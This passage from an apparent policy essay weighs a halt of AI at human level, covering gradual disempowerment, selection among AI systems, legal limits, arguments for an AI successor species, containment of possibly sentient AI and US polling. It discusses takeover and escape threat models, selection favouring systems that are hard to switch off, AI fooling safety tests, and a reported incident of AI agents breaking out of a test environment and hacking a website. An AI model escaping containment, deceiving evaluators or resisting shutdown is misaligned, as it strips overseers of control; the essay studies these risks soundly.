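Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice are the visible means of control, but this dependence underlies them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't mistreat everyone at once. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the army, people may keep the vote but lose the leverage that made governments respect it.

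Their comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose citizens receive generous public services but have little say in government. The comparison is better evidence that people lose political power when the state doesn't need them than that they become poor.

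A government could stop depending on human officials, soldiers and police if it had obedient, affordable machines with human-level ability. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest before it threatened anyone in power. Human-level AI could not predict unrest perfectly, but it could carry out mass surveillance. On the central estimate, the chips existing in January 2027 could run one full-time AI watcher for every 24 people on Earth.

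Other parts of their account seem to need more than human-level AI. They describe laws that nobody can understand, financial markets too fast for people to take part in, and a culture whose meanings people can't grasp. Human-level machines could produce some of this if they were very fast or very numerous, as a big enough bureaucracy already can. But a person with enough time could follow any single step, and could use other human-level machines to help. The danger would come from volume and speed, which governments can limit separately from intelligence.

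*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats volume as the problem. In its model, a fixed amount of human oversight can keep only a limited amount of AI activity in line with what people want. Beyond that limit, the economy drifts towards what the paper calls a Hollow Economy, in which measured activity grows explosively but people have little control. If one person could properly check the work of ten machine employees, the 340 million in the table would need 34 million supervisors. Among other remedies, the paper proposes using AI to train people faster, because automation removes the junior jobs in which future supervisors would have learned.

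People would surely notice some of this and object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. These scenarios include feedback that worsens the slide but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements, bans and open conflict. He argues that people respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it does, so upheaval could come well before AI could replace everyone.

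Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that each defence can weaken another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it solves their economic problem but gains power over them, because they depend on it and it no longer depends on their taxes. If it censors harmful AI-made culture, it gains control over what citizens read. These dangers are real, but they don't show that resistance must fail. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either, and he offers his historical cases as guides to possible mechanisms, not as forecasts.

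The timing of opposition probably matters most. Strikes work only while employers need workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies consist of people. A halt at human level would stop AI from improving but wouldn't stop firms and governments from adopting it. If opposition formed in the first few years, people would still have most of their leverage. After thirty years of adoption, even without better AI, they might have very little.

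### Selection among competing systems

Competition may favour traits other than obedience in AI, even if developers want obedient systems. Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI because it needs only three conditions: members of a population differ, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three when companies customise a model, copy what works and drop what doesn't.

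His example is a company that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". The first instruction gives the AI more options, so it will sometimes earn the company more money, and other companies will copy the approach. Systems that are hard to switch off also last longer. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any AI being smarter than a person.

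Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of AI systems have weak constraints and that they spread 10 per cent faster than the rest in each round of updates. They would be in the majority after 49 rounds, or about four years if companies updated monthly. If inspectors instead found and removed a tenth of the weakly constrained systems in every round, their relative growth factor would be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and their share would slowly fall. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which AI stays aligned with people only while somebody reliably penalises misaligned variants. The penalty could come from a monitor, a developer who retires the system or customers who leave.

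The later steps in Hendrycks's argument do depend on superior intelligence. He expects selfish AI to anticipate and defeat attempts to control it because it would be smarter than the people trying. He also thinks AI would have no reason to return favours once people had nothing to offer, but allows that reciprocity might make sense for AI about as capable as a human. At that level, selection could produce a lot of fraud, manipulation and waste, but people and their own AI systems might still be able to fight all of it.

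Unlike nature, customers also choose with a purpose. Dogs descend from wolves, but breeders decided which ones had puppies, and dogs are mostly no threat to their owners. Mohseni cites domestication as a lasting relationship between unequal partners in which one gains great influence over the other's reproduction. A halt could give people that influence over AI if they kept control of which models ran and who could modify them. They would lose it if AI systems took over designing and approving their own successors, which would require only AI as good as today's engineers.

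### Whether law, property and force would hold

Defenders of a halt at human level can argue that people start with nearly all the power. Humans own the companies, write the laws, run the power stations and command the armies. The economist Robin Hanson holds that AI doesn't need to share human values if everyone accepts the same law, because people could then live on income from what they own. Human societies already work this way to some extent. Most rich pensioners couldn't defend their savings by force, but younger and stronger people rarely steal the money.

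Pensioners, however, are protected by police and courts that other people run. If AI ran these as well, people's property would be secure only as long as AI was willing to respect it. Ownership is also very uneven. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The people in charge of AI would be those running a few companies and the governments above them, and they could still disenfranchise most of humanity.

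Mohseni's model helps show how much leverage people would need. In it, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and Mohseni works out when people end up at least as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people, they need leverage, either because it depends on what they supply or because they can impose large losses on it.

Suppose AI makes resources twice as productive when people use them. People then need half of all resources to be as well off as before. Leaving them that much would be worthwhile for an indifferent AI only if it would be less than half as productive without them. If it would be just as productive without them, they would need the ability to destroy more than half of its maximum output. If AI instead made resources five times as productive, people would need only a fifth. Leaving them that share would be worthwhile if the AI were less than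 80 per cent as productive alone, or if people could destroy more than a fifth of its maximum output.

Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that people lose this leverage as AI becomes more capable. A halt would remove part of the reason for the assumption. If AI's total output stopped growing, the damage people could do by cutting off electricity would not shrink relative to that output. A halt would also ease a problem Mohseni takes from theories of war. A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, which gives the weaker party a reason to fight early. If neither side is gaining power, both have less to fear from waiting.

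But AI could become more independent without becoming more intelligent. According to Mohseni, AI would no longer need people once it could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Human-level AI comes close to meeting the first condition by definition. The second would require mines, factories and a great many robots, which would probably take decades to build if people were slow to approve them. Superintelligence might speed this up but isn't necessary.

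People's power to switch AI off can also weaken as they come to depend on it. Hendrycks expects some systems to become embedded in power grids, finance and people's private lives. If hospitals and payment systems relied on AI, a government that cut off electricity to the AI systems would harm its own citizens first. People could keep the threat of a shutdown credible by maintaining staff and equipment that can run essential services without AI, much as hospitals keep backup generators. Companies will not pay for this on their own, because it earns nothing in an ordinary year.

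The argument that law and property would protect people is much stronger for human-level AI than for anything beyond it. A halt would give courts and voters decades to respond to machines whose abilities they understood, and human police could use AI as good as any criminal's. But the argument also depends on people still controlling the courts, elections and police after decades of handing work over to AI, and a limit on intelligence alone gives no assurance that they will.

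### Limits on numbers, speed, autonomy and legal standing

A limit on total inference would do most to protect people's jobs and bargaining power. On the central estimate, freezing the chip stock in January 2027 would leave machines able to do about a tenth as much work as people, while waiting until mid-2029 would let them do as much as people. Like a cap on training, the limit would have to fall as software improved. People would lose a great deal of useful work under such a limit, including that of machine doctors and researchers.

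Speed limits would have smaller drawbacks. The cap on running speed that Aguirre proposes is probably too high to keep AI at a human pace, and a cap near the computing speed of one human brain would stop most of today's AI. It would be more practical to limit how fast AI can act where people most need to keep up. Regulators could require a delay before an AI's large trades, new regulations or military orders took effect, so that a person had time to read and reject them.

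Limits on autonomy matter most for weapons, electricity, chip factories and the making of new AI, because whoever controls these can overrule everyone else. Aguirre's strict liability would not be enough in these areas, because a company might risk a lawsuit if the profits were large enough. A law requiring human approval would be safer. Hendrycks predicts that companies will drop their checks after months or years without problems, so the law would also have to prevent approval from becoming a formality.

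Legal standing is the most disputed of the four. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work Mohseni describes, argue that letting AI systems own property and make contracts would give them a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. They exclude the most capable systems, which may need nothing from people, so their argument fits a world halted at human level better than one without a halt. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes holding AI agents liable through human-owned companies called A-corps. It responds to fears of disempowerment by noting that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

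That answer is incomplete if AI systems can accumulate wealth of their own. An AI doesn't retire or die, so it could reinvest everything it earned. At a return of 5 per cent a year, its wealth would grow about 130-fold over a century, while an economy growing at 2 per cent would grow about sevenfold. AI systems that began with 1 per cent of the world's wealth could end up with around 18 per cent just by reinvesting, and could use it to lobby the people who regulate them. Limiting how much AI systems can own, while keeping contracts and liability, would preserve much of the benefit that Salib and Goldstein want. If the systems could suffer or had interests of their own, this limit would need a moral defence as well as a practical one.

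If governments could enforce only some of these limits, they should start with the number of chips and human control over weapons, power supplies and new AI. People could then still correct a mistake about speed or property later. If the only limit were on intelligence, people would stay in charge only as long as companies and governments kept choosing to employ people they no longer needed.

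## Whether a successor species would fulfil or destroy humanity's potential

Supporters of a halt assume that machines running the world would be a disaster, but some philosophers and AI researchers think machines could be worthy successors, and that keeping people in charge forever might waste most of what life on Earth could become. If they are right, some of the controls that protect people from machines also block one of the better possible futures.

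### What a successor species is

A successor species is a population of AI systems that replaces humanity in deciding Earth's future. Aguirre uses the phrase in *The choice before us*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, and opposes building one. He compares our position to that of the Neanderthals, who died out partly or wholly because of our ancestors.

Succession depends on who holds final authority, so it can happen without anyone dying. If AI systems ran the courts and the army, designed their own replacements and could overrule any human government, they would have succeeded humanity, even if people lived quietly on pensions.

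If an engineered virus killed everyone and no AI was left running, humanity would go extinct without a successor. People who used gene editing to live for 300 years would be very different from us, but they would still be human beings or their children. If a million AI officials ran a country's tax office but an elected parliament could dismiss them, people would still govern. A computer copy of a human brain is a borderline case, because it would be software that remembered a human childhood.

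### The case for succession

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most direct argument. It has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including the capacity for love and joy.
2. They can leave out the faults that evolution gave human beings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
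3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could get more well-being out of them than people do.
4. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave them the resources. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could instead have fewer children than the last, and the final few people would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether this is a duty, but says it would be "the good and decent thing".

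Shiller supports the fourth premise with the example of global warming. Most people think it is wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet if this harms later generations far more than it benefits us. But climate policy affects who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who suffer would never have existed under a different policy. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it brings about worse lives when better ones were possible. He thinks the same reasoning counts against having human children instead of happier artificial ones.

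Some would object that struggle is part of a good life. Shiller answers that designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of it, and that humans are unlikely to have got the ideal amount by luck. Others would prefer to improve people rather than replace them. He thinks repairing an existing body is probably harder than designing a mind from scratch, and that even a perfected person would still need farmland. Others value humanity for the sake of diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities.

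That last reply weakens Shiller's conclusion. Suppose artificial lives are twice as good as human ones and need a tenth of the resources. The resources that support human lives worth 100 could then support artificial lives worth 2,000. If people kept a tenth of those resources, human lives would be worth 10 and artificial lives 1,800, for a total of about 90 per cent of the maximum. People would also lose much less by sharing than by dying out, so sharing fits the fourth premise better. Shiller's argument therefore supports making room for artificial creatures more strongly than it supports human extinction.

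In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. But they could give our lives this meaning without ruling anyone.

Robin Hanson regards AI systems as literally our descendants and thinks it is a mistake to see them as rivals. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in *Quillette*, he argues that evolution made living things wary of rivals but indulgent towards their descendants, even strange ones. He says culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least 10,000 years, and developers are now passing that culture, including friendship, art, markets and law, on to AI. He compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those at home.

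Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a descendant broadly, as anything similar to you that you cause to exist and that tends to do the same in turn. This technically includes the pebbles that a kicked pebble sets moving. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. One reader objected that people love their biological children because of instinct and tradition, and that stretching a word gives them no reason to feel the same about software. The reader is right, because nobody has a duty to do what natural selection favours, even though it explains why parents love their children.

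Hanson's argument also applies less well to a halt at human level than to a ban today. He grants that once people on Earth and people in space both exist, it might make sense for each to favour their own side. Human-level machines would already exist when a halt at human level began, so by the same reasoning it might make sense for people to be wary of them. Hanson also judges descendants by whether they harm other descendants, and machines that displaced our grandchildren would do badly on that test.

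Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organisation can decide for the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. If no one can decide for the whole world and researchers will not stop at human level, an enforced worldwide halt would probably fail, but none of his four claims is a reason to think a halt would be wrong.

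Sutton also welcomes the change. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he says people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that the universe is moving from things that copy themselves, such as plants and people, to things that somebody designs and understands. He said we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring. Patel replied that kinship does little to settle whether we should hand over power. He noted that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to give them power.

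AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, makes a more cautious case. He asks which AI systems people should be glad to see inherit the universe, even if they are not trying to do what people want. He calls an AI a good successor if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If the future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must be worth more than 90.

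Christiano thinks some unaligned AI would meet this standard, because of the golden rule. If aliens faced a serious risk of extinction unless they handed their world to a civilisation like ours, we would want them to consider handing it over. He imagines every civilisation growing another in a computer simulation, testing whether it would show the same generosity to others, and handing over control only if it would. Generous civilisations would then swap worlds instead of each risking extinction. He admits the plan is implausible and even "completely insane", but uses it to argue that minds with a history like ours might deserve trust even if nobody had trained them to obey. Companies do not make AI by simulating civilisations today. He guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it, which is far below his standard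 for a good successor, though he thought the true figure could be zero or more than 90 per cent. He would still build aligned AI if possible and keep a good successor as a second-best plan.

### The case against succession

People now alive have not agreed to be replaced by a successor species. Sutton says that change should be voluntary, and Shiller rules out force, so neither supports a takeover caused by companies racing each other. Sutton's condition is also hard to reconcile with his prediction that succession is inevitable, because people would be unable to refuse it.

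Even a voluntary extinction would probably fail. Suppose 99 per cent of people had one child per couple and the other 1 per cent had four. If children followed their parents' example, the population would fall to about a fifth of its original size after three generations, but by the seventh it would be larger than at the start. Humanity would die out only if almost everyone took part and somebody eventually stopped the rest from having children.

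Many people also care about their own descendants for reasons unrelated to total well-being. *Why I am not a successionist* imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. However admirable the llamas are, this is different from chimpanzees evolving into something better. The author would prefer a future with our actual descendants to one with more total value but no people, and would accept an AI successor only if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

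Shiller would call a preference for our own kind a bias, like favouring one's own race. But most people think parents may favour their own children, as long as they don't harm anyone else's. In the same way, people may reasonably decline to replace themselves with happier beings that do not yet exist. This preference would not excuse treating such beings badly once they exist.

The successor might also have empty or alien values. Christiano says it is as realistic to compare future AI to a corporation as to a child, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that people often rely on the stereotype of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Such a narrow aim seems unlikely in systems that learn from human writing, but an AI can understand human values without caring about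 them, just as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it.

A guest post in Forethought's newsletter favours eventually giving AI systems a large part in decisions. It answers that human values will also change greatly over long periods, and that the future is likely to be far from ideal anyway. Both points seem true, but when human values change, the people who live with the result can object and change course, which they could not do after handing power to machines that had no reason to listen to them.

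A successor without consciousness might be worse than one with strange values, because there would be nobody to enjoy what it achieved. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which the blog post *The Future of Human Evolution, The Modern Chicken Evolution* (2019) quotes, Bostrom describes how a successor could start out conscious and lose its consciousness through competition. He imagines copies of human minds that run on computers and compete for work. One of them stops doing arithmetic because it can buy time on an arithmetic program. Then it hires a language program, and later one that makes its personal decisions. Each purchase saves money, and a mind that refused to outsource would lose business to those that did. In the end, as *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) summarises the idea, programs without consciousness do all the thinking.

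Christiano distinguishes whether a machine can feel from whether we would approve of what it wants, which people tend to confuse. A machine might be able to suffer and still want terrible things, or it might feel nothing and want things we approve of. A feeling machine with bad aims would deserve kindness but not power. He also worries that companies will build AI that is very good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who doubts its claims will look heartless.

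The argument for preferring a low compute limit also applies to succession. People can't take power back from the wrong successor, but if they wait too long, they can usually still hand it to a good one later. Christiano accepts this argument even though he thinks good successors are possible.

### Whether it would be wrong to contain human-level AI

A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, as a person or a dog does. Nobody knows whether a human-level AI would have it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems with moral standing, it will be extremely hard to keep humanity safe without mistreating them. Developers control AI by retraining it, switching it off, watching everything it does and testing it with made-up situations. Few people would think it acceptable to treat an innocent person that way. Hanson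 says that AI systems aligned in the way people demand would be "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled".

Mistreating AI minds could be an enormous wrong. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the world's AI chips could calculate as much as about 77 million human brains in January 2027. Suppose they all ran human-level minds and there was a 1 per cent chance that such minds had moral standing. There would then be a 1 per cent chance that people were mistreating all 77 million of them, more than the population of France.

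Containing AI by limiting its intelligence does not obviously wrong anyone, since an AI that never becomes a superintelligence is no more a victim than a person who never becomes a genius. Deleting a mind that wants to continue, or training it not to complain, is harder to justify. Developers could instead make AI that is content to serve, which might prevent suffering, but we would be horrified if parents used drugs or surgery to make a child happy with a life of obedience.

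Quarantine is a useful comparison for containing an AI with moral standing. Governments may confine people who have done nothing wrong if those people might be dangerous, but governments should treat them decently, look for less restrictive methods and release them when the danger has passed. By that standard, containing the AI could be right for some years but would be much harder to justify forever.

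### The containment tradeoff

Under tight containment, AI systems run only at monitored sites, own nothing, and have no say in which systems come next. They are therefore unlikely to replace people, but this containment also rules out good successors and may wrong the systems if they have moral standing. Under loose containment, AI systems can own property, refuse work, and help design later systems, as long as none exceeds human level. This makes both good and bad successors more likely.

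The right choice depends on whether such minds matter morally, how likely they are to have good values and how much weight to give people alive today compared with the long-term future. The table below uses invented numbers to show how these judgements combine. In this example, the chance that AI replaces people is 5 per cent under tight containment and 50 per cent under loose containment.

For the long-term future, a good successor is worth 100, people staying in charge is worth 50, and a bad successor is worth 0. If AI minds matter morally, tight containment loses 10 points for mistreating them. If they don't, containment loses nothing, but even a well-meaning successor is worth 0. For people now alive, a good successor is worth 50, staying in charge is worth 100, and a bad successor is worth 0.

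| Do the minds matter? | Chance of good values | Weight on people now alive | Tight | Loose | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 10% | 47 | 66 | Loose |
| Yes | 80% | 90% | 91 | 70 | Tight |
| Yes | 20% | 10% | 44 | 37 | Tight |
| Yes | 20% | 90% | 90 | 53 | Tight |
| No | 80% | 10% | 52 | 30 | Tight |

In the top row, for example, tight containment is worth 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 80 − 10 = 41.5 for the long-term future and 97 for people now alive. With a 10 per cent weight on people now alive, the total is 0.9 × 41.5 + 0.1 × 97, or about 47.

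With these numbers, loose containment is better only if the minds matter, their values are probably good and people alive today don't get too much weight. In the top row, loose containment remains better until that weight reaches about 47 per cent. With the weight at 10 per cent, loose containment is better only if the chance of good values is above about 37 per cent.

The table leaves out two important possibilities. As Greaves points out, an AI without feelings might still create many happy beings, which would make the bottom row much less clear. Also, concern for people now alive could favour loose containment if freer AI would cure diseases sooner. If loose containment alone brought cures that raised the value of staying in charge from 100 to 150 for people now alive, it would narrowly become the better choice in the second row.

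People can avoid part of the tradeoff, because not every control that prevents a takeover hurts an AI. A ban on AI control of chip factories would make people much safer and might matter very little to an AI that wanted interesting work and a secure existence. Developers could also store a retired system's weights instead of deleting them, so that someone could run it again later.

Good treatment might even make people safer. Wiblin, summarising an interview with William MacAskill, describes the idea of training AI to dislike risk. An AI that preferred a modest but guaranteed reward to a gamble on world domination would have a reason to accept a deal, much as people in rich democracies rarely rebel, because they have too much to lose. This would work only if training produced that preference and the AI trusted people to honour the deal. Inspectors would still have to watch these systems closely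 and switch off any that became dangerous, so the conflict Bradley and Saad describe would remain.

### Whether a temporary halt avoids the tradeoff

A temporary halt might let people keep AI under firm control now and leave the question of succession to later generations, as Aguirre proposes. MacAskill's similar idea of "viatopia" is to aim first for a state from which people could go on to something better, rather than for a particular utopia.

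The benefit of waiting depends on how much people learn. With the long-term values from the table and a 50 per cent chance that a possible successor is good, handing over power now is worth 50, the same as never handing it over. If later generations could always tell a good successor from a bad one, they would hand over power only to a good one, and waiting would be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. If they judged correctly 80 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 65. If they could do no better than toss a coin, waiting would be worth 50, no more than handing over power now.

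People might learn a good deal about AI systems' values by watching how the systems behaved over decades, although the systems might fool them, as they might in safety tests. Consciousness would be harder to study, because an AI that has read millions of descriptions of pain can describe pain whether or not it feels any. People would also have a strong motive not to investigate too closely, because an economy that depended on unpaid machine labour would lose a fortune if researchers found that the machines had moral standing. Slave owners had the same kind of motive, and many of them convinced themselves that slavery was good for the people they enslaved.

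Later generations would also be choosing on behalf of the AI systems. If those systems have moral standing, a vote among humans alone would exclude the systems being confined. But if each copy could vote, a company could create a million supporters overnight. One compromise might be to appoint human guardians to speak for AI systems, as courts do for young children, though the guardians would have to guess what the systems wanted.

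Ending a halt also can't undo what happened during it. If 77 million minds with moral standing spent 50 years under tight control, their confinement would total nearly four billion years. With stored weights, people could apologise to some of these minds and treat them better afterwards, but could not give back the lost time.

People and AI systems could share the future. Under a deal proposed in the guest post in Forethought's newsletter, current values would govern our own region of space, while AI systems elsewhere would create as much value as they can. Space is so large that people would give up very little of what they could ever use. But the deal would be hard to enforce, because AI systems with nearly all the resources could break it at any time. People would have to be confident of the AI systems' values before agreeing, which is a reason to learn about those values first.

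A halt well below human level, like the one MIRI's researchers propose, would avoid more of the tradeoff, since simpler systems are probably less likely to have moral standing and less able to take over. It would not avoid all of it, because a machine might not need human-level intelligence to matter morally, just as many people think a mouse can suffer although it can't do arithmetic. If governments stop at human level, they should plan from the start for the possibility that they are confining beings who matter, and set dates for reviewing how they treat them.

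## Whether people would accept a lasting halt

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but few choose to stop it when strict safety rules are another option. Even a large majority in a poll would not be enough to sustain a halt for several decades, because people would have to keep supporting it after they had to give something up for it. A popular halt could also be unfair. If it delayed cures, a healthy majority might support it for fifty years while the delay harmed sick people who had no good reason to agree.

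### What Americans say about stopping AI

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore prolong the ban even after scientists were satisfied. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories, including Trump ally Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, the top US military officer under Presidents Bush and Obama.

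The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, published a poll with it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,000 US adults polled opposed developing superhuman AI, either for ever or until it was provably safe and controllable. Fortune reported that the whole 64 per cent wanted proof of safety first, but nearly half of them had said "never".

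Other pollsters offered different choices. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose among a pause, a slowdown, the current pace and a faster one. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports the results of that question, and 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* describes the sample.

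| Date and sample | Choice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| | Develop superhuman AI only once it is shown to be safe | 34% |
| | Never develop expert-level AI | 17% |
| | Halt expert-level AI until it is shown to be safe | 40% |
| 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no rules | 63% |
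| | A ban on more powerful AI, rather than mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | A pause until experts can assess safety, rather than a slowdown or no slowdown | 30% |

The June poll is the best evidence that wording matters, because the same people answered all the questions. Support for a ban fell by two-thirds when the alternative was safety standards instead of no rules. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules to 38 per cent when the alternative came with safeguards. Many people who say they want a ban seem to want oversight of AI.

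But a safety standard that no company could meet would stop superintelligence as completely as a ban. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Governments might therefore win far more support for a halt by presenting it as a test developers must pass. People could feel cheated, though, if they later realised that nobody had ever expected a developer to pass it.

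In September 2026, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported large support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Eight days later, *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Both polls could be right despite the apparent conflict, since someone who prefers a slowdown may still support a pause if it is the only bill on offer. At the end of October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

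Few of these questions are about a halt at human level. The closest is about expert-level AI, which 57 per cent would also stop, at least for now. Many people would therefore want the limit set below human level. Only 17 per cent would rule out expert-level AI for good, and only 30 per cent would do so for superhuman AI, so a permanent halt has much less support than a conditional one.

All these polls also covered only Americans. A worldwide halt would need people in China, India and Africa to at least tolerate it, and their hopes and fears about AI may be quite different.

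### Whether support would survive the costs

Some pollsters do mention a drawback. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo*, 2026), 80 per cent of US adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. But people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see slower development as a sacrifice. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would support a halt if it meant waiting another 20 years for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

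Losing ground to China is a more realistic drawback. In a poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent thought it important to compete with China on AI, but 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading on innovation. These answers are encouraging for supporters of a halt, but they come from people who believed that America was ahead or level. Voters might answer differently if China had just built something that America had banned.

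In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online community for sharing AI models. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the open letter asking for ways to pace development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for controlling the pace of the most powerful models. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

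President Trump opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. On 29 September he announced an agreement with technology executives that their companies would police themselves, with some outside review. Members of Congress from both parties had proposed binding rules, but Pointer reported in October that none was likely to pass soon.

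Alarming incidents, public support and requests from inside the industry led to one cancelled product and a voluntary accord, but no binding limit. OpenAI gave something up by cancelling a release, but it could still sell its older models and reverse its decision at any time. A compute halt would require every company to give up all its more powerful models for decades, far more than the limits OpenAI called for in November.

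One reason for the lack of action may be that neither party expected to win or lose many votes over AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a late September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Although 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it, only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats to do better and 21 per cent the Republicans.

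Many people also doubt that they can affect the outcome. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that most Americans expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI. People who feel this way may answer a pollster honestly and then do nothing. They might support a halt much more actively if one existed and seemed to work.

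### What has sustained restraint on other technologies

Countries have given up or held back useful technologies before, sometimes for decades. American utilities started no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2013. Regulators kept adding requirements until new reactors cost too much to build, though they never banned them. Most people hardly noticed, because they still had power from coal and gas and had never had the cheap electricity that more reactors could have supplied.

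A halt at human level might last for the same reasons. People would keep the AI they already used, and they would not know which patients a more powerful system would have cured. The harm would become obvious only if some country broke the halt and cured such patients.

Restraint has also lasted where people find a technology repugnant. Scientists could probably have produced many genetically altered children by now, but when a Chinese researcher produced some, his colleagues condemned him and he went to prison. Disgust is less likely to restrain a government that sees a military advantage. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them in secret. Superintelligence would have more military use than human cloning, so a taboo would probably not be enough to maintain a halt.

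*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (*Philosophy of AI*), discusses what it would take to ban dangerous AI for thousands of years. It cites the Hindenburg disaster, which it says ended the development of airships, and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. But it also points out that air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, yet governments have not banned cars, and cars keep getting bigger. People seem to put up with a lot of harm from things they use every day. The Hindenburg is also weak evidence that people will give up a technology they want, because aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway.

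None of these restraints has lasted anywhere near a thousand years, as Cappelen and colleagues admit. Even a 50-year halt would have to survive 12 American presidential elections. If each election had a 5 per cent chance of bringing in a government that ended the halt, the halt would have about a 54 per cent chance of surviving them all. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the halt's chance of survival would be about 89 per cent. By the end, everyone who had been old enough to vote when the halt began would be at least 68, and it would depend on people who had never seen the danger that persuaded their grandparents.

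### Whether accidents could build support

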